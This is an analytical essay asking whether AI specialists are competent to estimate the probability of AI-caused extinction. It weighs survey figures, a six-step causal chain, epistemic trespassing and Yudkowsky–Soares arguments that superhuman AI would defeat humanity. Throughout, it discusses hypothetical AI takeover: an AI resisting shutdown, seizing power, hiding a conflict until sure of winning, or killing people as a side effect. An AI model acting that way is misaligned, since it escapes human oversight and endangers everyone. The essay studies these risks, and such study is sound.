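# Is the probability of AI-caused extinction a question for machine learning experts?

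## Extinction estimates and the people who give them

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the ends their makers intend.) According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger also gave an estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but rated the risk from existing models as low. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

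People in the AI industry have long made estimates like this one, which they call p(doom), short for the probability of doom. In September, this one reached a wider audience when Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views within days. Hubinger had offered the figure as a personal opinion, but others repeated it as something firmer. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) credited it to a "top Anthropic researcher". A former British minister, Darren Jones, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that when the experts themselves are saying this, you would have to be a "moron" not to listen. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) reported that remark in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* and complained that no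 one seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at the number.

Some reporters were more careful, such as Scribner (2026), who told readers in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, who put the risk at 10% to 20% in an August CNN interview and called any such figure "a wild guess". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* recounts that Hinton told the BBC a few weeks later that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, a remark that is compatible with the earlier one but more useful for a headline.

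Hubinger has some obvious qualifications for giving such a number with authority. Alignment researchers directly study whether AI systems do what their makers want, and, as Axios pointed out, people inside the companies see models that the public has not seen. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that these qualifications fall well short of what an estimate requires. Gold says journalists hear "10%" from an alignment lead and assume it is an expert estimate, when the lead's expertise is narrow and does not extend to biology, infrastructure, government or the ways complex systems fail. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, disclaims any expertise on the subject but still holds that mathematicians have the right sort of training to contribute to it.

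### What the numbers are numbers of

People in this debate often use the word "doom" for four different outcomes, so it helps to know which one an estimate refers to before asking who is right.

AI extinction means that AI causes so many deaths that fewer than 5,000 humans remain, a threshold taken from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest. An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. That would be more than 800 million people, but over seven billion could still be alive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting disempowerment in which people survive without control over their future. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not people die.

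One person can hold different views on takeover, mass death and extinction. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the board of its foundation that same week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that "most people could die" as a result. He therefore expects a takeover under those conditions and considers mass death possible, but he gives no figure there for extinction.

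Estimates of other bad outcomes are sometimes reported as estimates of extinction. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sets that figure beside Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction, as evidence that influential people had shared Hubinger's position for years. A week later the data journalist Amanda Shendruk, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and listed Amodei at 10% to 25%, though "really, really badly" would surely also cover a lasting dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world.

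Estimates depend on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. In the XPT, the same group of AI specialists gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for AI extinction, a fourfold difference.

### A chain of links

Extinction would also require a long series of steps, any of which might not happen. The usual way to estimate the probability of such a series is to use conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. For example, the chance that a particular sailor drowns this year is small, but it is large given that the sailor's ship sinks in mid-ocean. To get the probability of the whole series, one takes the probability of each step given all the steps before it, and multiplies these together. For AI extinction there are six steps. The examples below come mostly from arguments that the XPT's teams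 made and that Rose Hadshar collected with the tournament's organisers.

1. Someone builds advanced AI. Forecasters argued over whether recent progress would continue or whether it would need new breakthroughs.
2. The AI pursues harmful ends, whether its own or those of a person using it. It might, for instance, act to prevent people from shutting it down.
3. The AI gains power, or people give it power. Companies and governments might hand over critical systems because that is so much more efficient, or hold back because it looks risky.
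4. Institutions fail to stop it. Regulation might work, and humans would defend themselves.
5. It has the physical means to kill on a global scale. Forecasters proposed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and nanobots; sceptics answered that the logistics would be extremely hard.
6. Everyone dies. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to pay the high cost of killing them.

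Someone who gives each of the six links a probability of 70% ends up with an extinction estimate of about 12%. If that person then decides that institutions would probably cope, and cuts the fourth link from 70% to 7%, the estimate falls to 1.2%, even though their view of AI hasn't changed. To reach a figure like Hubinger's, 10% over six links, the links must average about 68% each (the sixth root of 0.1).

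Machine learning research bears directly on the first two links, which are the technical questions of what AI systems can do and what they will try to do. The third link is mixed because it involves both technical matters, such as an AI's skill at hacking, and non-technical ones, such as a general's willingness to delegate. The last three are non-technical and depend on politics, war, biology, industry and logistics.

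Hubinger's reasons concern the start of this chain. They were that AI may soon improve itself, sooner than people at Anthropic had thought, and that no one has a plan for aligning the result. Coxon addressed the next link, writing of coming systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. The critics also disputed particular links. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. His doubt is about the first link, and AI research might settle it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. That claim is about the fifth and sixth links, where Marcus's training gives no more authority than Hubinger's.

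### Where the numbers come from

Individual remarks make the news, but three larger exercises supply most of the figures that people cite.

The XPT is the most elaborate source of these estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions a few months to two years ahead. The other 80 were experts, including 32 AI specialists; the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. Two analysts chose the experts from hundreds of applicants by their publications and work history, and the AI group included both published researchers and people who study AI risk. The pool was slanted toward the effective altruism movement, which counts extinction risk among its main causes. About 42% of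 the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, the organisers also asked participants to predict what the other participants would say, and paid them for accuracy. The organisers hoped that people with good arguments would persuade the others, but mostly they didn't. At the end, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The 3% is the median answer of 29 volunteers, though people often quote it as what AI experts think.

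In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. The assumption therefore narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold. The samples were small and the follow-up defined extinction less exactly, but these figures suggest that most of the disagreement is about what would happen once such systems existed.

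The second exercise is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. They counted as an expert anyone who had recently published at one of a handful of leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 such researchers took part. This group was far larger and less hand-picked than the XPT's. Its members knew machine learning, but they could qualify without having studied AI safety, war or epidemics. One of several wordings asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kestin and Soares (2026) repeat both figures as a benchmark in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Strictly, neither figure is an extinction estimate,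 because the question also covers disempowerment and the answers do not show how much of the 5% stands for each. The question also sets no date.

Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to the audience of a talk Soares gave at Harvard about the dangers of superintelligence. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer rose from the range around 50% to the range around 70%. People who choose to attend such a talk are no guide to expert opinion, so their answers are less interesting than the change in the question's wording. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That assumption settles much of the fourth link in advance, so the answer no longer depends on what the respondent believes about governments.

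The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the most recent exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same people in repeated waves. Its experts are a broader group than the XPT's AI specialists and include computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives expert medians of 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the medians are 5% and 10%. Some forecasters again relied on a judgment about institutions, writing that they doubted the death toll would ever reach a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller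 disasters to prompt protective rules first.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 29 AI specialists | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT, 2022 | 30 AI specialists | Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% |
| XPT, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 published researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
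| LEAP, 2026, if progress is slow | Experts on AI, economics and policy | Catastrophe | 2050 | 1% |
| LEAP, 2026, if progress is slow | Experts on AI, economics and policy | Catastrophe | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026, if progress is rapid | Experts on AI, economics and policy | Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% |
| LEAP, 2026, if progress is rapid | Experts on AI, economics and policy | Catastrophe | 2100 | 10% |

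Hubinger's figure is an outlier compared with these. He puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gives less than half that probability to a far milder outcome over more than twice the time. Hubinger may know something that the panel does not, but the September headlines did not represent the settled view of the field.

### Three positions

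There are three main positions on whether any of these people are the right ones to ask. One, suggested by Gold's complaint, is that the estimate requires several disciplines, because machine learning covers only part of the chain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the case to a wide public, argue that a sufficiently superhuman AI would defeat humanity whatever the details of politics, weapons or logistics, so the non-technical links would not matter. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that no discipline can supply the estimate, because nobody who offers one has special knowledge, evidence or models to base it on.

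## The case that the estimate belongs to several disciplines

Gold's complaint about Hubinger's figure is that an alignment researcher's knowledge runs out well before the end of the chain. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI causes extinction only if every link holds, from someone building advanced AI to the deaths of people in the most remote places on earth.
2. Several of these links are political, military, biological or industrial.
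3. Training in machine learning gives a person no special evidence about those links and no special skill at judging them.
4. A probability for the whole chain is an expert judgment only to the extent that the person giving it can judge the links expertly.
5. So when an AI specialist gives a number for extinction, it is an expert judgment only in part.

The argument limits what an AI specialist can vouch for, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong. The number could even be too low, since someone who knows little about epidemics may underrate them as easily as overrate them. Someone who understands only the technical links can still give an upper bound, because extinction can't be more likely than any link it depends on. If there is a 20% chance that anyone builds an AI that pursues harmful ends, the chance that such an AI is built and kills everyone is at most 20%. A lower bound, such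 as Hubinger's "more than 10%", is harder to give because it requires a view on all six links.

### Ballantyne on trespassing

Philosophers call this fault epistemic trespassing. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. One of its examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and accused the medical establishment of fraud when its studies found no effect. Ballantyne objects to trespassers giving confident answers, but not to people investigating another field's questions.

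On his account, an expert has enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. A field is just a set of questions, which can be very narrow and need not match any university department. By this standard, "AI" is too broad to be one field. Newspapers would call both an engineer who makes training runs cheaper and a researcher who tests models for deception AI experts, but only the researcher has studied whether AI systems will pursue harmful ends.

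Some questions need evidence or skills from two or more fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions, or hybrid for short. His example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers have all studied. Whether AI will cause an extinction looks like the same kind of question. Someone who knows they answered a hybrid question from only one field also knows they left out material that a reliable answer requires. Ballantyne thinks this is a reason to be less confident, though he doesn't say by how much.

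Trespassers can defend themselves by saying that the other field has no evidence bearing on their view, that their own field's evidence alone settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks each defense works only occasionally. Dismissing a field fairly takes some knowledge of it, though most people know enough to dismiss astrology. And if one field's evidence settled a hybrid question, it would be odd for informed people to keep disputing it.

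Ballantyne spends longest on whether skills carry over between fields, and draws on psychology to answer this. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when the researchers presented it as a problem about warfare. In another, historians and high school students tried to reconstruct the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. The historians did better than the students, and specialists in American history did better than the other historians. So skills do carry over, but less well to fields further from one's own. The surest sign that they have carried over is a track record in the new field. Ballantyne compares the trespasser to a classical pianist who claims to be able to play bebop without having studied it, and who should show this by playing. Timothy Gowers defends mathematicians' contributions on extinction risk in a similar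 way, by saying that they have the right training. That may well be true of the reasoning, but a mathematician would still have to get the facts about pathogens from somebody else.

Ballantyne also offers remedies. People can learn the other field properly, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. They can retreat to narrower questions that their own field can answer. They can make their claims conditional, saying what follows if another field establishes a particular result. Or they can work with people from the other field, who act as a check on them. He calls this an easement, after the legal right to cross a neighbour's land.

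### The links one at a time

The two technical links fall within an AI specialist's expertise, but even there the answer depends partly on investment, chips and electricity, and the harmful goals might be those of a terrorist using the system.

Whether an AI then gains power depends partly on what generals will hand over to it, which nobody can settle by studying neural networks. The XPT's teams disagreed about this. In the written reasons that Hadshar collected, one team expected armed forces to bring AI into decisions about nuclear launches so that they could respond faster to a suspected attack. Another saw no reason for them to do so, because nuclear warfare involves delays that make the extra speed worthless.

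An AI specialist's training covers institutions even less. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* makes a similar point about the pandemic: a person who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve typically isn't competent to judge whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs. Likewise, a researcher who can tell whether a model is deceiving its users may have no idea whether a parliament would act on the finding.

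AI specialists may have part of the skill needed to assess the physical means of killing, since someone who builds statistical models for a living could probably learn to read an epidemiologist's. But they lack the evidence about real pathogens. They have neither the skill nor the evidence to judge whether anyone would survive on remote islands or in forest villages.

Hubinger's stated reasons, about self-improving AI and the lack of an alignment plan, therefore fall within his expertise, but his probability of extinction goes well beyond them. If he had followed Ballantyne's advice, he might have given a probability that AI escapes human control, assuming governments do nothing to prevent it. Kestin and Soares included a similar condition in their question to the Harvard audience. Such a condition makes the answer less useful as a forecast, but the answer then reflects more accurately what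 the person giving it knows.

### How would it kill everyone?

The XPT's teams treated extinction as a practical problem, asking how anyone would kill everyone, and said little about credentials. One team reported that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people, which would take enormous resources even for a superintelligent AI that was already killing people. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes, who rely on nobody else. Those tribes alone have about twice as many people as would be needed to avoid extinction under the tournament's definition.

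Other objections concerned motive. Villagers in Papua New Guinea would not be rivals to an AI that wanted to stop people from switching it off. One team compared them to raccoons, which nobody expects an AI to exterminate. Another objection was that an AI that meant to do without humans would first have to secure chips, mines and robot factories, while the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan might all try to stop it. A team that considered engineered pathogens noted that making a new one takes a great deal of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and doubted that an attacker could do this without help from the people it was trying to kill.

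Forecasters with higher estimates had answers to most of this. They argued that overconfident militaries might adopt AI without understanding it, and that Covid had shown how much harm disrupted supply chains can cause. They also had a good reply to the point about raccoons: people could die as a side effect. One team suggested that an AI that wanted to prevent metals from corroding might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere without any concern for living things. It would then not need to reach people in remote places such as Papua New Guinea. But whether any industry could remove enough oxygen, and how long that would take, is a question for atmospheric chemists and engineers, so this reply also depends on expertise outside machine learning.

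These exchanges support the claim that much of the disagreement lies outside machine learning. They are weaker evidence about who was right. Many of the participants were generalists, and what they wrote about survival seems to draw on general knowledge and online searches rather than expertise. The population of the Sahara is a useful starting point, but an anthropologist would want to know how many of those people could live without outside trade.

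### What the sceptics argue

Prominent sceptics mostly don't use the argument from expertise. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later the computer scientist Andrew Ng responded in a letter, *Existential Risk?*, that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Ng never suggested that the signatories, who included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had spoken outside their field, and he felt obliged to keep an open mind because he thought so highly of them.

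Ng also cited another computer scientist, Chris Manning, for the view that a large and quiet majority of the AI community does not share these fears. Citing that majority presumes that AI specialists are the right people to ask. Ng cited the linguist Emily Bender too, who called the talk of doom a distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance, which is an argument about priorities. Ng's remark that no nuclear power had publicly considered letting AI launch nuclear weapons on its own was a claim about military policy, on which he had no more authority than the people he was answering. Gary Marcus and Cal Newport, in their replies to Hubinger and Coxon, also argued that the risk was low.

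Gold argues from the limits of expertise, as did a commenter under Hadshar's write-up of the tournament. The commenter reasoned that extinction by a rogue AI would require some kind of war or struggle with humanity, so predicting it is partly geopolitical forecasting. The commenter would take an AI researcher's predictions about AI seriously, but not a prediction that AI would build all-powerful nanomachines and take over the planet in a month. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and doubt that anyone has the expertise to make the estimate.

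The claim that AI specialists can't judge the whole chain is easily confused with the claim that the risk is low. Someone who says the risk is low has estimated the whole chain and needs to be able to defend that estimate. A person can doubt that AI specialists are able to judge the chain without making any estimate, and can consistently be very worried.

### Who is harmed by a trespass

Ballantyne's critics disagree with him about what trespassers do wrong, and the answer affects how much blame someone like Hubinger deserves. Ballantyne thinks it is mainly a fault in the trespasser's own reasoning. DiPaolo (2021) argues in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* that trespassers abuse the authority that comes with expertise and neglect how vulnerable non-experts are to it. On his view, two alignment researchers would do little harm by exchanging p(doom) estimates, since each knows how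 far to trust the other's, but a senator who hears the same estimate from "the experts" would be more vulnerable to their authority.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (Satta, 2022) describes the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. The state charged him with attempted murder, which required an act that could have killed. Saliva does not transmit HIV, and a professor who directed research on the virus testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown that it did. But the prosecution called a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, neither trained in infectious diseases, who both said that spitting could transmit the virus. The jury convicted Weeks. A third prosecution witness, an infectious disease physician, called the possibility "low but certainly not zero". Satta suspects that even this was a mild trespass, since nothing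 in the record showed that the physician had researched HIV.

Satta wants courts to forbid such testimony. For ordinary settings, Satta quotes the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's gentler proposal that experts speaking outside their field should say they are not speaking as experts if listeners might think they are. Hubinger partly did this by presenting the figure as a personal opinion, so any fault lies partly with the people who repeated it as something firmer.

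### Squatters and neighbours

Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects to the metaphor of trespassing. In practice, the people already working in a field decide who owns it by recognising one another as experts, so they may be squatters themselves. Smith's examples include a school of macroeconomists who cited each other's work and won Nobel prizes for models that, in his view, bore little resemblance to reality. Outsiders also bring benefits that Ballantyne leaves out. Smith mentions the sociologist and journalist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued for masks early in the Covid pandemic, when health authorities were advising against them, and turned out to be right. *Friend or Foe?* (2024) makes a similar case from the history of science, where some major discoveries depended on people working outside their own fields.

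This is a fair warning, especially as no established discipline owns the question of AI extinction. If AI specialists had waited for a qualified profession to raise it, it might not have been raised yet. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that in a new kind of crisis, experts from other fields may have a duty to speak where they would normally defer. But most of the benefits Smith describes come from outsiders finding ideas and catching mistakes. He cites a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters each came up with more novel ways to make the other groups' safety gear comfortable than their own. Novelty is useful for listing possible dangers, but less obviously so for estimating a probability, which requires weighing the outsider's idea against everything that insiders know.

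Fields also overlap more than the talk of trespassing suggests. An AI researcher who has spent years with virologists, testing whether models could help someone make a pathogen, will have learned enough to notice some bad claims about laboratory work, though not enough to be a virologist. If authority fades gradually like this, an AI specialist may have a fair amount on engineered pathogens, less on how governments respond to an outbreak, and almost none on the Sahara.

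Some AI specialists have gone further and deliberately studied the other links. The XPT's AI group included people who work on AI risk, and they had probably read something about pandemics or nuclear war. This is the most serious challenge to step 3, which concerns what machine learning training provides, not what a particular person has learned since. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, accept that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think. But they add that trespassers also need a sense of when to defer, and to whom, which comes from long experience in a field and is harder to get from reading. A well-read outsider may know what two virologists have said without knowing which of them other virologists take seriously.

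Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found few that considered infrastructure, politics or how societies might act. The reviewers are openly critical of this literature, and they excluded the books and blog posts where much of the debate takes place, so individual specialists may know much more than appears in the journals. Still, it is up to anyone who gives a probability for the whole chain of events leading to extinction to show what they know about the parts outside their own field.

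### The same objection in reverse

If AI specialists go outside their field when they judge how governments would react, so do political scientists when they assume that governments could switch an AI off. A biologist who says that no pathogen could kill everyone is also relying on a view about what a much better designer than any human could make. The argument works just as well if "political science" replaces "machine learning" in step 3 and the list of links is changed to match.

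The XPT offers some support for this. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, said in remarks quoted under Hadshar's write-up that many of his peers suspected recent progress in AI was another round of hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. One of them thought how an AI could understand causality was a great mystery, until McCluskey pointed him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Another participant remembered a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Anecdotes like these make it harder to treat the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate as the considered judgment of people who had mastered the technical links, though they don't show that the estimate is wrong.

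A commenter on the same results argued that the AI specialists were the better placed of the two groups, because most people grow up with geopolitics in the news and have a passable idea of how it works, whereas few had any such idea of AI before about 2023. This argument has some merit, but familiarity can mislead. Ballantyne draws on the finding by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that people who know little about a subject also tend to be poor judges of how little they know. That seems likely to happen with a subject that everyone follows in the news.

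The objection leaves the original argument intact and extends it to every other discipline, because a political scientist's estimate of the probability of extinction is also only partly an expert judgment. But a high estimate requires every link to be fairly likely, while a low one requires only a single link to be nearly impossible. If biologists and anthropologists could show that nothing would ever reach the last few thousand people, they could rule out extinction without settling the arguments about alignment. Those arguments would still matter a great deal to the other eight billion people.

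But the biologists and anthropologists would have to show this for an AI of any ability, and their evidence comes from a world without one. Ballantyne warns that retreating to a narrower question works only if that question belongs to one field, and few questions in the AI chain do. Whether governments could stop an AI depends on how capable it is and how early anyone notices, so a political scientist can only say what governments would probably do about an AI of a given ability, with a given amount of warning. Yudkowsky and Soares think every such answer is the same above a certain level of ability.

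## The case that superhuman capability makes the other links irrelevant

The idea that a capable enough machine would win regardless of the details is older than Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on gorillas themselves. He also defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let an AI dominate the world. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

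An AI could cause extinction without dominating the world, for example by releasing a plague that killed everyone and then failing along with the power grid. The argument depends on decisive capability, meaning ability so far above the human level that the AI would win any conflict with humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists the abilities Bostrom had in mind. Such an AI could design better AI, hack software across the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, plan attacks that nobody would detect in time, and invent cheap weapons that overpower armies.

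In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing to a superhuman AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on earth dropping dead in the same second. He thought it would need only a moderately good connection to the world, such as internet access, to make itself independent of human infrastructure. His example involved microscopic machines, but he offered it as a minimum for what the AI could do, so showing that these machines wouldn't work would not answer his argument. He and Soares argue similarly in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They admit that it is hard to say which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but they think it safer to predict that these would come close to the limits set by physics.

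### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky explains in *Belief in Intelligence* how it can be reasonable to be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. An ordinary player watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster can't predict Kasparov's next move, but can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport in a strange city, Yudkowsky doesn't know which way the car will turn at any junction, but he still expects to catch his flight.

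This argument undercuts much of what the XPT's sceptics wrote about extinction. They asked how an AI would get past the armed forces of six countries, or reach people in the Sahara. On Yudkowsky's view, that is like asking an amateur to name the move Kasparov will win with, and being unable to think of one doesn't make the amateur any safer.

Unpredictable moves alone don't show that a player will win, though. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises*, another Yudkowsky essay on this theme, noted that an opponent who moves at random is also hard to predict, and everyone expects to beat that opponent. Confidence about the outcome has to come from knowing something about the player. In the airport example, Yudkowsky says he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, is a good enough planner, and knows the city well enough to drive there.

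Kasparov's long record of victories settles all this in his case. No AI has a record of fighting humanity, so people have to argue about whether one would know "the city" well enough, meaning armies, laboratories, power stations and everything else it would have to deal with.

### What the argument does to the estimate

Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the technical links, meaning that people build an AI far more capable than any human and that it pursues harmful ends. The combined probability of the other four links is then the chance that such an AI kills everyone. The table shows how the extinction estimate changes with that probability, and how likely each of the four links would have to be, on average, to produce that probability.

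| Chance that the AI kills everyone | Extinction estimate | Average for each of the four links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 1% | 47% |

If the other links have a combined probability of 0.95, the questions about politics, war, biology and logistics lower the extinction estimate only from 20% to 19%. An AI specialist could reasonably ignore them, because any error in the 20% would matter far more. If the combined probability is 0.05, the estimate falls to 1% and depends almost entirely on the specialist's judgment about other people's fields. Two people who agree completely about AI can therefore give extinction estimates that differ by a factor of 19. Someone who gives 0.95 and 0.05 equal weight ends up at 10%, and would learn more about the risk from finding out which is right than from almost any result about alignment.

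If "decisive capability" means enough capability to defeat humanity, then an AI that has it wins by definition, but the first link becomes harder to judge. AI specialists can try to forecast how capable future AI will be. Whether that much capability is enough to beat humanity also depends on how well people can defend themselves and how hard it is to make weapons. These non-technical questions are now part of the first link, where they are easier to overlook.

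An AI could also defeat humanity without killing everyone. Karnofsky counts it as a defeat if AIs enslave people or forcibly contain them. Yudkowsky and Soares try to link defeat to extinction in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also from the supplement, where they suggest that an AI could wipe people out incidentally while using up the Earth's resources. Someone who is sure that humanity would lose, but sees an even chance that the AI would leave some people alive, belongs in the 0.5 row.

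### Chess without a queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested the analogy by playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The usual rating formula gives a decent amateur like titotal about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish, so titotal removed some of its pieces before the start. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen and about half without its two bishops. When only a rook was missing, titotal needed about 50 games to win once. When only a knight was missing, titotal lost every game.

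titotal's method was to avoid bad mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible, so that the extra queen counted for more and more. Humanity might have a much larger advantage than a queen over an AI that it caught early. The AI would still depend on people for electricity and computers, and all the world's armies could be against it.

But a better program might succeed at a disadvantage where another fails. Stockfish's programmers didn't design it to play without a queen. Others have since built an engine for that purpose, Leela Queen Odds, and it does far better from the same position. Still, no amount of skill can overcome every disadvantage, because a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone.

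The argument therefore depends on how large a material disadvantage intelligence can overcome, and we can't work that out for a real war from chess. titotal accepts that intelligence could probably overcome a larger one in war than in chess, since human generals have often beaten much larger armies and a real conflict leaves room for secrets, betrayal and new technology. A commenter added that a superintelligence would hide the fight until it had made sure of winning. That may be true, but the AI would have to stay hidden while it was still weak. Whether developers would catch it then is partly a technical question that AI specialists can help answer.

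People can also underestimate how much skill matters. In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a chess player called Mr. Humman reasons that the most important lessons come first, so an opponent with two or three times as much practice can be only slightly better. Yet he declines to bet money on beating that opponent. The parable is a fair warning against assuming that human ability is near the top of the scale, but it is another story about chess.

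### Experiments, materials and time

A chess player can see the whole board and knows all the rules. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes how AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to decisively beat the chess program Stockfish in under 24 hours without studying any human games. It could do this because a simulated game of chess is exactly like a real one. A simulated infection differs from a real one, so someone who wants to know what a new pathogen does has to grow it and wait.

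Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, but they first concede part of it. If a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes. The hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

The same arithmetic applies to research. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a project, no amount of faster thinking can make the project more than ten times as fast. An AI that thought 100 times faster than people would finish it in about a ninth of the time. One that thought 10,000 times faster, the minimum that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would barely improve on that.

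They reply that a clever enough researcher would also cut the waiting. It could get more out of existing data, or run many quick and unreliable tests at once and untangle the results. It might order one bacterium that makes a long series of drugs instead of ordering the drugs themselves from a laboratory. If it had ten good guesses about how something worked, it might skip the test and build a device that would function whichever guess was right.

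The historical examples they give are less conclusive. The Human Genome Project finished two years early on a fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Those savings, 13% in time and 10% in money, are modest for a project on which many intelligent people worked hard to remove delays. It helps their case more that most of the mapping happened in the last two years, after the methods had improved. Their other main example is Einstein, whose theory of gravity already had support from the known orbit of Mercury before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919, but an orbit is much simpler to reason about than an immune system.

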